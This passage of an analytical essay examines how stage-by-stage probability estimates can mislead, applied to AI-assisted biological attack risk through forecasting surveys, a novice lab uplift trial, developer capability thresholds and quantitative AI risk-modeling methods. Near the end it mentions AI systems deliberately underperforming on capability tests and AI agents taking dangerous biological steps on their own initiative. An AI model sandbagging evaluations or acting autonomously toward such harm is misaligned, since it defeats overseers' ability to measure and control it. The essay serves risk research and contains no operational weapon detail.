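Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They gave their own figures for each input, saw the result those figures implied, and then made a final judgement of the overall risk. Their median was 0.1% a year without the new AI capabilities and 0.6% with them, and Righetti found that the model approximated their final judgements well. This is one of the few cases in which the same people have made both stage-by-stage and overall estimates of the risk of a catastrophe. But they had read his reasoning and seen the calculated result before making their final judgements, so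 the agreement is weak evidence that either method is right. The six experts also expected AI to raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's estimate of 981,000.

### A survey about the final outcome

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people directly for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. According to Righetti, the sample was 46 experts in the field and 22 superforecasters.

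These numbers look close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%, but they describe different events. The survey covers attacks by individuals, large groups and states, and it includes accidents of the kind that Lipsitch and Inglesby debated with Fouchier. This broader scope makes its event more likely than Righetti's, while the higher death toll makes it less likely. The AI capabilities that trigger the increase also differ. The two results aren't independent, because Righetti based some of his inputs on answers from the same survey.

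The survey also asked about individual stages, but multiplying those answers would be risky. The median expert put the chance that a science graduate could obtain the necessary materials at about 10% in a world without mandatory checks on suppliers. That estimate covered any graduate, not only those who had already shown the skill to do the laboratory work, so Righetti treated it as a lower bound. Putting it straight into a chain of probabilities would be the error of false independence, even though the experts had answered the question correctly.

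The experts' overall figures avoid that problem, since experts can judge the overall risk without specifying how the stages are linked. But readers can't tell whether a respondent who said 0.3% was thinking about rare intent, difficult laboratory work or something else. The 1.5% is also conditional on AI having passed the virology test, and a world in which that had happened would probably differ from today's in other ways, perhaps with better laboratory automation or better defences. The gap between 0.3% and 1.5% may therefore include more than the effect of AI assistance. Righetti's calculation changes only the inputs that he thinks AI would affect, so it isolates that effect better but leaves out whatever else would change.

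## Does the objection defeat the sceptical case on AI and biology?

The sceptics in the last section put no probabilities on their obstacles, so the objection applies mainly to the conclusion many readers draw, that an attack needing so many things to go right must have a negligible probability. Each of the three faults Yudkowsky describes would weaken that conclusion in a different way, and a laboratory trial published in 2026 provides some data for checking them.

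### Does passing one stage predict passing the next?

The critic argues that skill, money and patience help at every stage of an attack, so a sceptic who judges each stage for a typical member of the public wrongly treats the stages as independent.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that involved no dangerous agent. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence modelled on real virology work. All participants had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Five of the 76 people with only the internet finished the core sequence (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

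The trial also shows how strongly the tasks were linked. In the internet group, the pass rates for the three core tasks were about 55%, 18% and 12%. Their product is 1.2%, or less than one of the group's 76 people, but five people finished. Part of this gap arises because participants could attempt the last task only after passing the first, so the 12% already accounts for the first task. Multiplying just the last two rates gives 2.2%, a third of the true figure. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, five or more people would pass both less than 1% of the time.

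The chain rule gives the right answer if we take the tasks in the order first, last, middle. About 55% passed the first task, 21% of those passed the last, and 56% of those passed the middle one, so 6.6% passed all three. The middle task's pass rate tripled, from 18% to 56%, among people who had passed the other two.

Dropping out explains some of the link, since people who left early failed everything after that. But even among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, about two and a half times as many people passed both tasks as would be expected if the tasks were unrelated. The link was weaker in the AI group, where four people passed both tasks and about two would have done so by chance. Hong and colleagues also found that statistical models predicted results much better when they included a term for each participant's general ability. The numbers are small, but this is close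 to a direct observation of a common factor.

The sceptic can reply that this shows only that laboratory skills are correlated. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that each stage of a weapons programme requires different expertise and gives the material another chance to spoil. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve. She also argues that fitting the stages together is a difficulty in itself, which a list of separate stages leaves out.

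Hong's participants did not face that difficulty. They did each task separately, in a laboratory somebody else had stocked, and nobody was trying to catch them. The 6.6% is therefore probably higher than the success rate novices would achieve under real conditions, and the threefold link between two laboratory tasks is little evidence of whether good laboratory workers are also good at secrecy.

A common factor also can't raise the total probability above that of the least likely stage (the Fréchet bound). Intent is the best candidate for that stage. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine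 that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them.

But the cap applies to each person, and there are a great many of them. Righetti put intent at well under one in a million a year for every group and still got a noticeable total. AI may also affect intent. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra lists motivating someone to cause harm as one of AI's hard-to-measure effects.

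Multiplying typical pass rates across laboratory stages ignores how success at one stage changes the odds at the next, and in this trial that caused a threefold to fivefold error. Nobody has shown a link of that size between laboratory work and the other stages. If attacks are rare because few people intend them, correcting the laboratory figures has a limited effect on the overall estimate.

### One AI system at several stages

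An AI system can itself be a common factor. A model good enough to help with planning is probably also better than average at fixing failed experiments, so a forecaster who is unsure how good the models are should expect them to help at several stages or at none. Suppose a system has an even chance of multiplying the probability of each of five stages by 1.8, and otherwise does nothing. The average gain per stage is 1.4, which compounds to 5.4 over five stages, but the average of the two possible outcomes (18.9 and 1) is about 10. Uncertainty about the AI system therefore raises the expected risk, provided the probability of every stage has room to rise.

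AI helps novices a lot with biology problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems of this kind, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems that experts had tried.

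Hong's participants used many of the same models and gained much less. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to pass a typical laboratory task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The gap between the two ratios is inexact because one measures accuracy on a problem and the other measures success at a practical task, but it is what the sceptics would have predicted.

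A gain of 1.4 per stage sounds modest, but over five stages it compounds:

1.4⁵ = 5.4.

The trial can't settle whether the gain compounds like this, which is the most important open question about AI as a common factor. If the same uncertain gain applied at every stage, compounding the ends of the interval would put the risk with AI anywhere from 0.22 to 123 times the risk without it. The trial was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

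The limited laboratory evidence suggests that gains do not fully compound across stages. A gain of 1.4 on each of three core tasks would give 2.7 if the gains fully compounded, but Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates a gain of 1.32 for the whole sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35). They could not test stages outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials or avoiding detection, where the gain might be larger or zero.

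There is also a reason to expect less than full compounding, and it comes from the objection itself. Take the earlier example in which 20% of actors are capable and pass each stage with probability 0.9, while the rest pass with probability 0.2. An AI system could raise the average pass rate at each stage from 34% to 47.6%, which is a gain of 1.4, in several ways:

| How the AI system helps | All five stages without AI | All five stages with AI | Overall gain |
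| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every actor has the same 34% chance at each stage, and AI raises it for all | 0.45% | 2.4% | 5.4-fold |
| AI raises less capable actors from 20% to 37% at each stage | 11.8% | 12.4% | 1.04-fold |
| AI turns about a quarter of the less capable actors into capable ones | 11.8% | 23.3% | 2-fold |

AI multiplies the baseline by 5.4 only in the first row, where skill makes no difference. In the second row, capable actors already account for nearly all the successes, and AI doesn't help them. A critic who says that skill links the stages is right to raise the sceptic's baseline, but should then expect AI to multiply it by less. It is inconsistent to correct the baseline for dependence and still multiply it by 5.4.

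The second row changes if weak actors are far more common. With a thousand of them for every capable actor, the same help would multiply the expected number of successes about eightfold. So the answer depends on the mix of weak and capable actors as well as on how good the AI is.

Two further results complicate the sceptical reading of the trial. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, but it is consistent with a small benefit spread over many stages. The other result concerns why AI didn't help more. Sceptics could attribute this to tacit knowledge, and participants in both groups did name YouTube as their most useful resource.

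Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second cause. Their analysis of participants' conversations, by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, shows that the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 are more accurate. Poor model quality was therefore part of the barrier, and that part is shrinking. But accurate advice is far from enough to complete an experiment, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't tell good instructions from bad becomes weaker as models give fewer bad instructions, but her argument about skills that people learn only by working side by side does not.

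### What the developers concluded in 2026

AI companies judge for themselves whether a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic uses two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model meets the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons with catastrophic potential. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and better-resourced teams.

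According to the summary, Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, likely crossed CB-1. Anthropic released the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 with protections suited to a model with CB-1 capabilities, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable system.

CB-2 is harder to interpret because its wording changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give threat actors significant uplift but says they don't meet the new wording. A reader who sees only "threshold not met" could miss that the models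 might have met the old one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same finding for a later model, points out that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

OpenAI's statements changed in the same direction. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that by April 2025 the company had concluded that its models were approaching its "high" risk level. This was only months after Peppin and colleagues had cited OpenAI's earlier, reassuring results. Transformer reported that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

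These findings count against the claim that AI adds nothing to a search engine, but they are much weaker evidence about the whole chain of steps to an attack. A careful company should treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities before it is certain, because that is a decision about safeguards. Much of the testing behind such decisions measures knowledge and planning. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found that the model improved people's performance on weapons-acquisition tasks by a factor of 2.53, and the company tightened its protections as a result. When it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

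CB-1 is also a capability threshold, so a model can cross it without changing how many people want to use the model. The sceptics draw a similar distinction between helping experts and replacing them. If Anthropic is right that its models can't yet stand in for scarce experts, the sceptics are right on an important point.

### Other routes and repeated attempts

Sceptical arguments are usually about a novice with a chatbot. Skilled people and institutions could also cause a catastrophe, and they skip most of the stages that the sceptics call hard. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than novices. Filippa Lentzos, one of the sceptics in the last section, has a similar view. She says that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente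 cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The summary describes organisations that already have the resources as the more immediate risk.

There is some sign of this in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous biological work. Some of it resembled research that legitimate laboratories do to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't establish bad intent. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic said it had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices, because it judged those models too weak to help sophisticated users in dangerous research. A threat assessment that covers only novices leaves out such users, so it gives a lower bound on the risk, as Carlsmith's six premises did for AI takeover.

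Sceptics answer that skilled actors existed before AI. The relevant risk is the increase due to AI, and someone who already has a laboratory may need a chatbot least.

Another route to catastrophe needs no human attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* considers AI agents that take dangerous steps on their own initiative, and states that there is no public evidence that such an agent has started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one.

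Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make the strongest claim about routes to misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, they argue that the simplest route would need only foundational laboratory skills, so security should not depend on inexperience. If they are right, a sceptic who treats advanced skill as a necessary stage is counting one stage too many. The Hong trial is a rough check on what "foundational" means for beginners. More than half passed the first core task without AI, although people traditionally learn those skills from a mentor. Fewer than one in five passed either of the other two.

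Being able to retry a stage also raises the chance of passing it. If each of eight stages has a 50% chance of success on a single try, the chance of passing all eight is 0.4%. With two independent tries at each stage, it rises to 10%, and with three, to 34%. A sceptic's estimate for each stage should therefore be the chance of eventually passing it.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, however. In the example of actors with unknown skill, the chance of passing all five stages on one attempt is 11.8%. Ten independent attempts would raise that to 72%, but ten attempts by the same actor raise it only to about 20%, because actors who lack the skill keep failing. Hong's participants could try each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, and about 6% finished the sequence. Outside a trial, each attempt also costs money and risks discovery.

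The historical record is the sceptic's best protection against overlooking a route, because a count of actual attacks includes every route that was open at the time and every link between stages. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. No individual or small group is known to have caused an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, the size Righetti modelled.

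That record is less informative than it looks. Righetti puts the yearly risk at 0.15% without new AI capabilities and 1.05% with them. The chance of no such epidemic in the last 50 years would be 93% at the lower figure and 59% at the higher one. The record is only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower figure, so it does little to show which is right. If 20 past attackers had all aimed at an epidemic and failed, the rule of three would still allow a success rate of up to about 15% per attempt.

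Direct estimates can also be unreliable. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No large biological attack followed, but the question covered so many kinds of attack that this proves little about biology.

AI also changes who belongs in the reference class. Past attackers had both the motive and at least some means, which Transformer notes rarely go together. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview that Thorstad quotes, said that as biotechnology gets cheaper, the pool of people that could include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" becomes thousands or millions of times larger.

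Righetti estimated that 89,000 people could do the laboratory work without AI and 981,000 with the level of AI help he imagined, an elevenfold increase. The yearly risk rose only sevenfold, because the additional people were less likely to try. Even if all 220 million people in his model became capable, the pool would be about 2,500 times its present size. Ord's factor of "thousands" is therefore near the maximum possible from today's starting point, and "millions" makes sense only when measured from a time when a handful of people had the skills.

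The record therefore remains good evidence about what AI doesn't affect, such as how rarely people want to do this and how often the police or internal quarrels stop them, but it is poor evidence about stages where AI may already have changed the odds. The Hong trial suggests that the change was small for novices doing laboratory work in mid-2025. Freely downloadable models may increase it later, since RAND's researchers found the ones they tested comparable to the leading systems, and a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it.

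### Middling probabilities can favour either side

The tendency to choose probabilities near the middle can make a product too high as well as too low, so applying the third fault to biology requires some idea of how likely the stages really are. The trial offers an unusual way to test this.

Before the study started, Hong and colleagues had to estimate how many participants would succeed so that they could recruit enough people. For the internet group, they assumed pass rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three core tasks. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Assuming some correlation between success on two of the tasks, they expected 18.8% to finish the sequence, nearly three times the true figure. Experts and superforecasters also overestimated the share who would finish, predicting 12%.

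The planners expected AI to double the completion rate and the forecasters expected slightly more, but it seemed to help less than either group expected. The result doesn't rule out a doubling, because so few people finished. The planners' guesses also may not have come from a dislike of extreme numbers, since they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. Still, three middling numbers for three difficult tasks produced an overestimate, whereas Yudkowsky's objection would lead a critic to expect an underestimate.

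The effect would be far greater for intent. A forecaster who won't go below 1% for the share of people who would try in a given year implies 2.2 million attempts a year among the 220 million people in Righetti's model. Righetti avoided this by using rates such as 0.3 per million, so his estimate can't be dismissed as a series of overcautious guesses near 50%.

A sceptic might underestimate the knowledge stage. If 80% of would-be attackers could find what they need and the sceptic estimates 50%, the total is too low by a factor of 1.6. That is small compared with the uncertainty about intent. This kind of error helps the critic's case only if the critic can name several likely stages that the sceptic has underestimated.

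### Which sceptical claims survive

The claim that information alone doesn't make someone an attacker has held up best. Fourfold gains on computer-based tasks became a small and uncertain gain in the lab, and the lab trial left out several stages that might be even harder. Guerra, who works on reducing the risk, also calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. The claim that few people want to cause mass harm also survives, because the objection gives no reason to think that more people do, though it would be less reassuring if easier methods tempted more people to try.

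Other claims have weakened. Peppin and colleagues' finding that chatbots offered no measurable advantage over the internet was fair in 2024 but no longer holds for knowledge and planning tasks. Tacit knowledge looks less like a fixed barrier now that some of the failures in the trial turn out to have come from bad advice. The weakest argument counts obstacles. Eight obstacles that one capable person can pass all of may protect less than a single obstacle that hardly anybody passes, so the number of obstacles means little without the chance of passing each one and how those chances are linked.

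Setting every stage high to make up for the fallacy is also a mistake. Raising eight stages from 50% to 90% raises their product from 0.4% to 43%. Success at the earlier stages justifies raising a later estimate only as far as the evidence supports. In the internet group, passing the first task raised the chance of passing the last from 12% to 21%, a large increase but still far below 90%. Someone who has already raised the later stages for this reason and then adds an allowance for common factors counts the same link twice, which makes the estimate too high, whereas Fouchier's double counting of vaccines made his too low.

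The historical record also counts against high estimates, though it can't distinguish between low ones. If serious attackers had a 43% chance of causing an epidemic before AI, and only five past attackers had tried to cause one, the chance that all five would fail was about 6%. With ten attackers, it was less than half a percent. Anyone who favours such a high estimate today has to attribute most of the increase to AI, and the one randomised laboratory trial of that size found no such effect for the models of mid-2025.

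## How can a stage-by-stage estimate guard against the objection?

A forecaster can address each of the three faults Yudkowsky identifies, but every remedy takes time or requires guessing another number. An invented example shows how much each remedy matters. Suppose a project has three stages. Taking each stage by itself, 20% of attempts would pass the first, 20% the second and 10% the third. Multiplying these rates gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or a 0.4% chance of success per attempt.

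### Use few stages

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, describes a trade-off in how finely to divide an outcome. A narrow question is easier to answer, shows where the risk comes from, and may match an existing test of an AI system. But an expert who estimates a broad step, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network, can draw on knowledge of how often such groups succeed by any means. Dividing the step forces the modeller to name particular means and leave others out. The experts may also picture different means, in which case the product of their answers doesn't describe an attempt that any of them had in mind.

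Murray and colleagues stop dividing a scenario into smaller steps once an expert can estimate each one. They leave out steps that are helpful but not necessary, and steps whose failures an earlier step already counts. Including either kind would wrongly lower the product. If a forecaster's 20% for the second stage already allows for getting caught, adding a fourth stage, "avoids getting caught", at 50% would halve the answer by counting the same failure twice.

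With fewer stages, the pull toward the middle also compounds fewer times. The best places to divide are where the forecaster has data or where informed people disagree. Suppose 8% of recorded attempts got past the first two stages. The forecaster can then treat the two as one stage with a probability of 8%, without knowing how they affect each other, because the count already includes any such effect. Estimating 20% for each stage and multiplying would have given 4%. However, combining the stages loses detail, so someone who thinks that AI helps only with the second stage can't tell from the 8% how much the total should change.

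### Ask for each probability in order

The remedy for false independence is to estimate each stage as if the forecaster had just watched somebody pass all the earlier ones. Suppose 10% of attempts come from skilled actors, who pass the three stages with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Everyone else does badly enough that the overall pass rates are still 20%, 20% and 10%. Someone who has passed the first stage is skilled with probability 40%, which raises the chance of passing the second stage to 40%. Someone who has passed both is skilled with probability 80%, and has a 33% chance at the third. The right answer is therefore

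0.2 × 0.4 × 0.33 = 2.7%,

nearly seven times the original product.

The chain rule holds for any order, so a forecaster can check an estimate by working through the stages in a different order. Starting from the third stage, the correct figures are 10% for that stage, 40% for the first given the third, and 67% for the second given both. Their product is again 2.7%. A forecaster who gets different totals from two orders has made a mistake. Matching totals are weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because someone who ignores the links between stages will get 0.4% in any order.

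This remedy takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues report that estimating a single model of AI misuse can take experts up to a month of part-time work, partly because they answer every question again for several levels of AI capability. The remedy also relies on people revising their beliefs enough when they imagine a surprise, which Yudkowsky doubted they could do.

### Make the common factor explicit

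A forecaster can instead average over the types of actor, as in the earlier example of an actor of unknown skill:

0.1 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4) + 0.9 × (0.133 × 0.133 × 0.067) = 0.0256 + 0.0011 = 2.7%.

This takes seven numbers instead of three, and the most important is the share of attempts that come from skilled actors. The table varies only that share, keeping the overall pass rates for the three stages at 20%, 20% and 10%.

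| Share of attempts by skilled actors | Second-stage pass rate among those who passed the first | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 22% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 29% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| 25% | 80% | 6.4% | 18% |

The last column assumes that a different actor makes each of the three attempts. If the same actor makes all three, the 7.8% falls to 6.2%, because an unskilled actor keeps failing. The share of skilled actors can't exceed 25% here, because at 25% they already account for everyone who passes.

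The correction therefore ranges from nothing to a factor of 16, and its size is an empirical question. A critic who points out that skill affects every stage has shown that the answer is above 0.4%, but not whether it is 0.6% or 6%. Data on each stage by itself can't settle this, because those figures are the same in every row. Researchers would have to follow people who had passed the first stage into the second. About 40 of them would give roughly an 80% chance of telling a 40% pass rate from a 20% one, and nobody would need to attempt the third stage. Telling 22% from 20% would take nearly 4,000 people, so a small trial could easily miss a 1% share of skilled actors, even though that share would raise the answer by half.

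The forecaster needs the share of attempts made by skilled people, not their share of the population. A trial with volunteers can measure how skill varies among people like them, but it can't show which kinds of people would try. The forecaster also needs to know whom the original figures described. If the 20%, 20% and 10% were estimated with an unskilled person in mind, they are not averages over all attempts, and adding a 10% share of skilled people gives an overall estimate of 2.9%.

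If there is more than one common factor, or more than two types of actor, a forecaster can use a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which uncertain quantities affect which and a table of probabilities for each quantity. Skill would have arrows to every stage it affects. As with the beta-factor model for pumps, the forecaster can then replace a general worry about dependence with specific numbers that somebody could measure.

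### Simulate with correlated inputs

Risk analysts often run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every uncertain input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a range of answers instead of a single figure, but it doesn't correct a false assumption that the stages are independent. If the computer draws the pass rate for each stage separately, the average answer in the example is still 0.4%, however much the rates vary. If it draws an actor first and uses that actor's rates at all three stages, the average is 2.7%.

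A forecaster who suspects that stages are related but can't say why can use a copula, a mathematical function that makes several events tend to happen together while leaving the probability of each one unchanged. It requires an estimate of how strong the connection is, and few people can judge that intuitively. In the example with 10% skilled actors, the correlation between passing the first stage and passing the second is 0.25, and passing the third has a correlation of 0.17 with passing each of the first two. Many forecasters would call these correlations weak and ignore them, yet they multiply the answer by nearly seven.

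### Add a term for unlisted routes

A forecaster can add the probability of reaching the outcome by an unlisted route. Bayesian network modellers call this probability a leak term. Conditional trees already allow for such routes.

Suppose unlisted routes succeed in 0.5% of attempts. Adding them more than doubles an estimate of 0.4%, to 0.9%, but raises an estimate of 2.7% only to 3.2%. This addition matters most when the product of the stages is small, and it is usually the number with the least evidence behind it. People who looked at shortened fault trees put too few problems under "all other problems", so counting past cases is better than guessing. If the list of stages would have missed two of ten past successes at similar projects, a forecaster can reasonably divide the product by 0.8, which raises 2.7% to just over 3.3%.

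A recent analysis of AI risk keeps this term in its main equation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Their formula is

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent outcome | catastrophe) + P(permanent outcome without the catastrophe).

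The formula doesn't require independence. Its last term covers cases such as people gradually handing decisions to AI systems until they can't take them back, with no single disaster along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that leaving the term out amounts to assuming it is zero. They also argue against multiplying an AI system's capability, autonomy, access and other properties into one risk score. A zero for any property would make the score zero, even though a person can do great harm with a system that has no autonomy.

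They also warn anyone using such a product to judge a safeguard that it may mostly prevent catastrophes from which people would have recovered. Suppose 1,000 possible futures include 100 catastrophes, 20 of them permanent, so the risk of a permanent catastrophe is 10% × 20%, or 2%. A safeguard prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the permanent ones. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 3.8%, but the chance that a catastrophe is permanent rises to 47%, so the product is 1.8%. An analyst who updated only the first figure would get 0.76% and greatly overestimate the safeguard's effect.

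### Estimate the opposite outcome

A further check, based on Soares's mirror argument, is to list what would have to go right for the outcome not to happen. In the example, all three attempts will almost certainly fail if none comes from a skilled actor. The chance that none does is 0.9³, or 73%, so the chance of at least one success is at most about 27%. Multiplying the stages for each type of actor gave 7.8%. The gap of roughly 20 points consists of cases in which a skilled actor tries but nobody succeeds. Anyone who disputes the 7.8% can therefore question how often skilled actors try or whether their chance of success is really about 26%. The drawback is that the second list will have missing routes and middling guesses of its own.

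### Compare the answer with other estimates

The forecaster should also write down a direct estimate of the outcome before multiplying anything, so that the product can't influence it. Suppose the direct estimate is 5% per attempt and the product is 2.7%. Either could be wrong, and averaging them would hide the reason for the gap. The forecaster should instead ask what would have to be true for the direct estimate to be right. In the example, about 20% of attempts would have to come from skilled actors. A forecaster who finds that plausible should raise the product, while one who finds it hard to believe and can't name a route to the outcome that the stages leave out has a reason to lower the direct estimate.

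A reference class can help to decide between the two. The chance that 40 comparable attempts would all fail is 85% if the true success rate is 0.4%, 34% if it is 2.7%, and 13% if it is 5%. Such a record would therefore count against the direct estimate, but it is only about two and a half times as likely under 0.4% as under 2.7%. People also have to judge which past attempts are comparable, and those who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about that too.

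### How current methods for AI handle dependence

Several groups have built some of these remedies into methods for assessing AI risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods that engineers use for reactors. To find routes that a single list would miss, assessors work forward from an AI system's abilities to possible harms, and backward from harms to their possible causes. Murray and colleagues summarise the probability of a harmful scenario as the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, times the chance of harm if somebody does. This formula has only three stages, each conditional on the one before.

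Assessors choose probability bands about a factor of ten wide instead of exact probabilities. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but if each of the three factors had its own band, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. To account for dependence, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors consider how pairs of an AI system's properties might combine to create new risks or worsen existing ones. They also suggest Bayesian networks for groups of scenarios that affect each other. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the assessors notice a common factor and how large they think its effect is.

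The SaferAI team went further when it applied its method to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for one kind of attack by one level of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Fixing the level of attacker removes much of the variation in skill, just as separating biologists from other people did for Righetti. Many of the inputs also depend on the AI system's score on a test of hacking ability, so a better AI system can raise the probability of several steps at once. The simulation takes all its inputs from one expert at a time, which avoids the problem with Froolow's shuffled forecasts.

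Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance of each step given only that the previous step succeeded, arguing that this gives the same answer because an attack fails if any step fails. That is right if passing a step means having passed every earlier one too, but not if an expert considers only the latest success. In the invented example, someone known only to have passed the second stage has a 20% chance at the third, not 33%, and using 20% lowers the answer from 2.7% to 1.6%.

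The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure. A real attacker might get through one step but leave traces that make a later step harder, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models miss this. They describe copulas and a Bayesian network with attacker skill as a common factor, but left both out of the cyber models for simplicity. They also set the leak term to zero. Both choices probably make the estimates too low. However, the models treat alternative ways of completing a step as independent, which makes the estimates too high if those alternatives tend to fail together.

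An estimate can also leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Better odds could attract more people. Suppose there is an even chance that AI doubles both, and otherwise it changes neither. Ignoring the link then makes the expected number of successes 10% too low. If AI instead has an even chance of multiplying both by ten, the expected number is 40% too low.

Murray and colleagues expect that, as such models grow, the most important common factor will be whether the tests behind their inputs underestimate what AI systems can do. Testers may fail to bring out a system's full ability, or the system may deliberately underperform. Either would make the estimates from every model that uses the test scores too low.

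### Have these methods been right?

Nobody appears to have checked the estimates from any of these methods against what later happened. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates to check. Wisakanto and colleagues designed their method largely for harms without precedent, so it may take years before anyone can check its estimates.

The tests of the SaferAI method mostly compare estimates with each other. In one, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. The team collected estimates from human experts for one of the nine models, and used an AI system playing the part of several experts for the rest. Where they had both, the AI's probabilities were close to the humans', but it often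 gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and then compare the predictions with the results. They also suggest comparing the models with the records of security companies, which see large numbers of real attacks. One model already predicts that ransomware groups of a certain size will each carry out many more attacks once AI systems can solve nearly all the tasks in BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to see. Even then, it would be hard to show that a particular level of AI capability had caused it, because AI systems and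 patterns of attack are both changing quickly.
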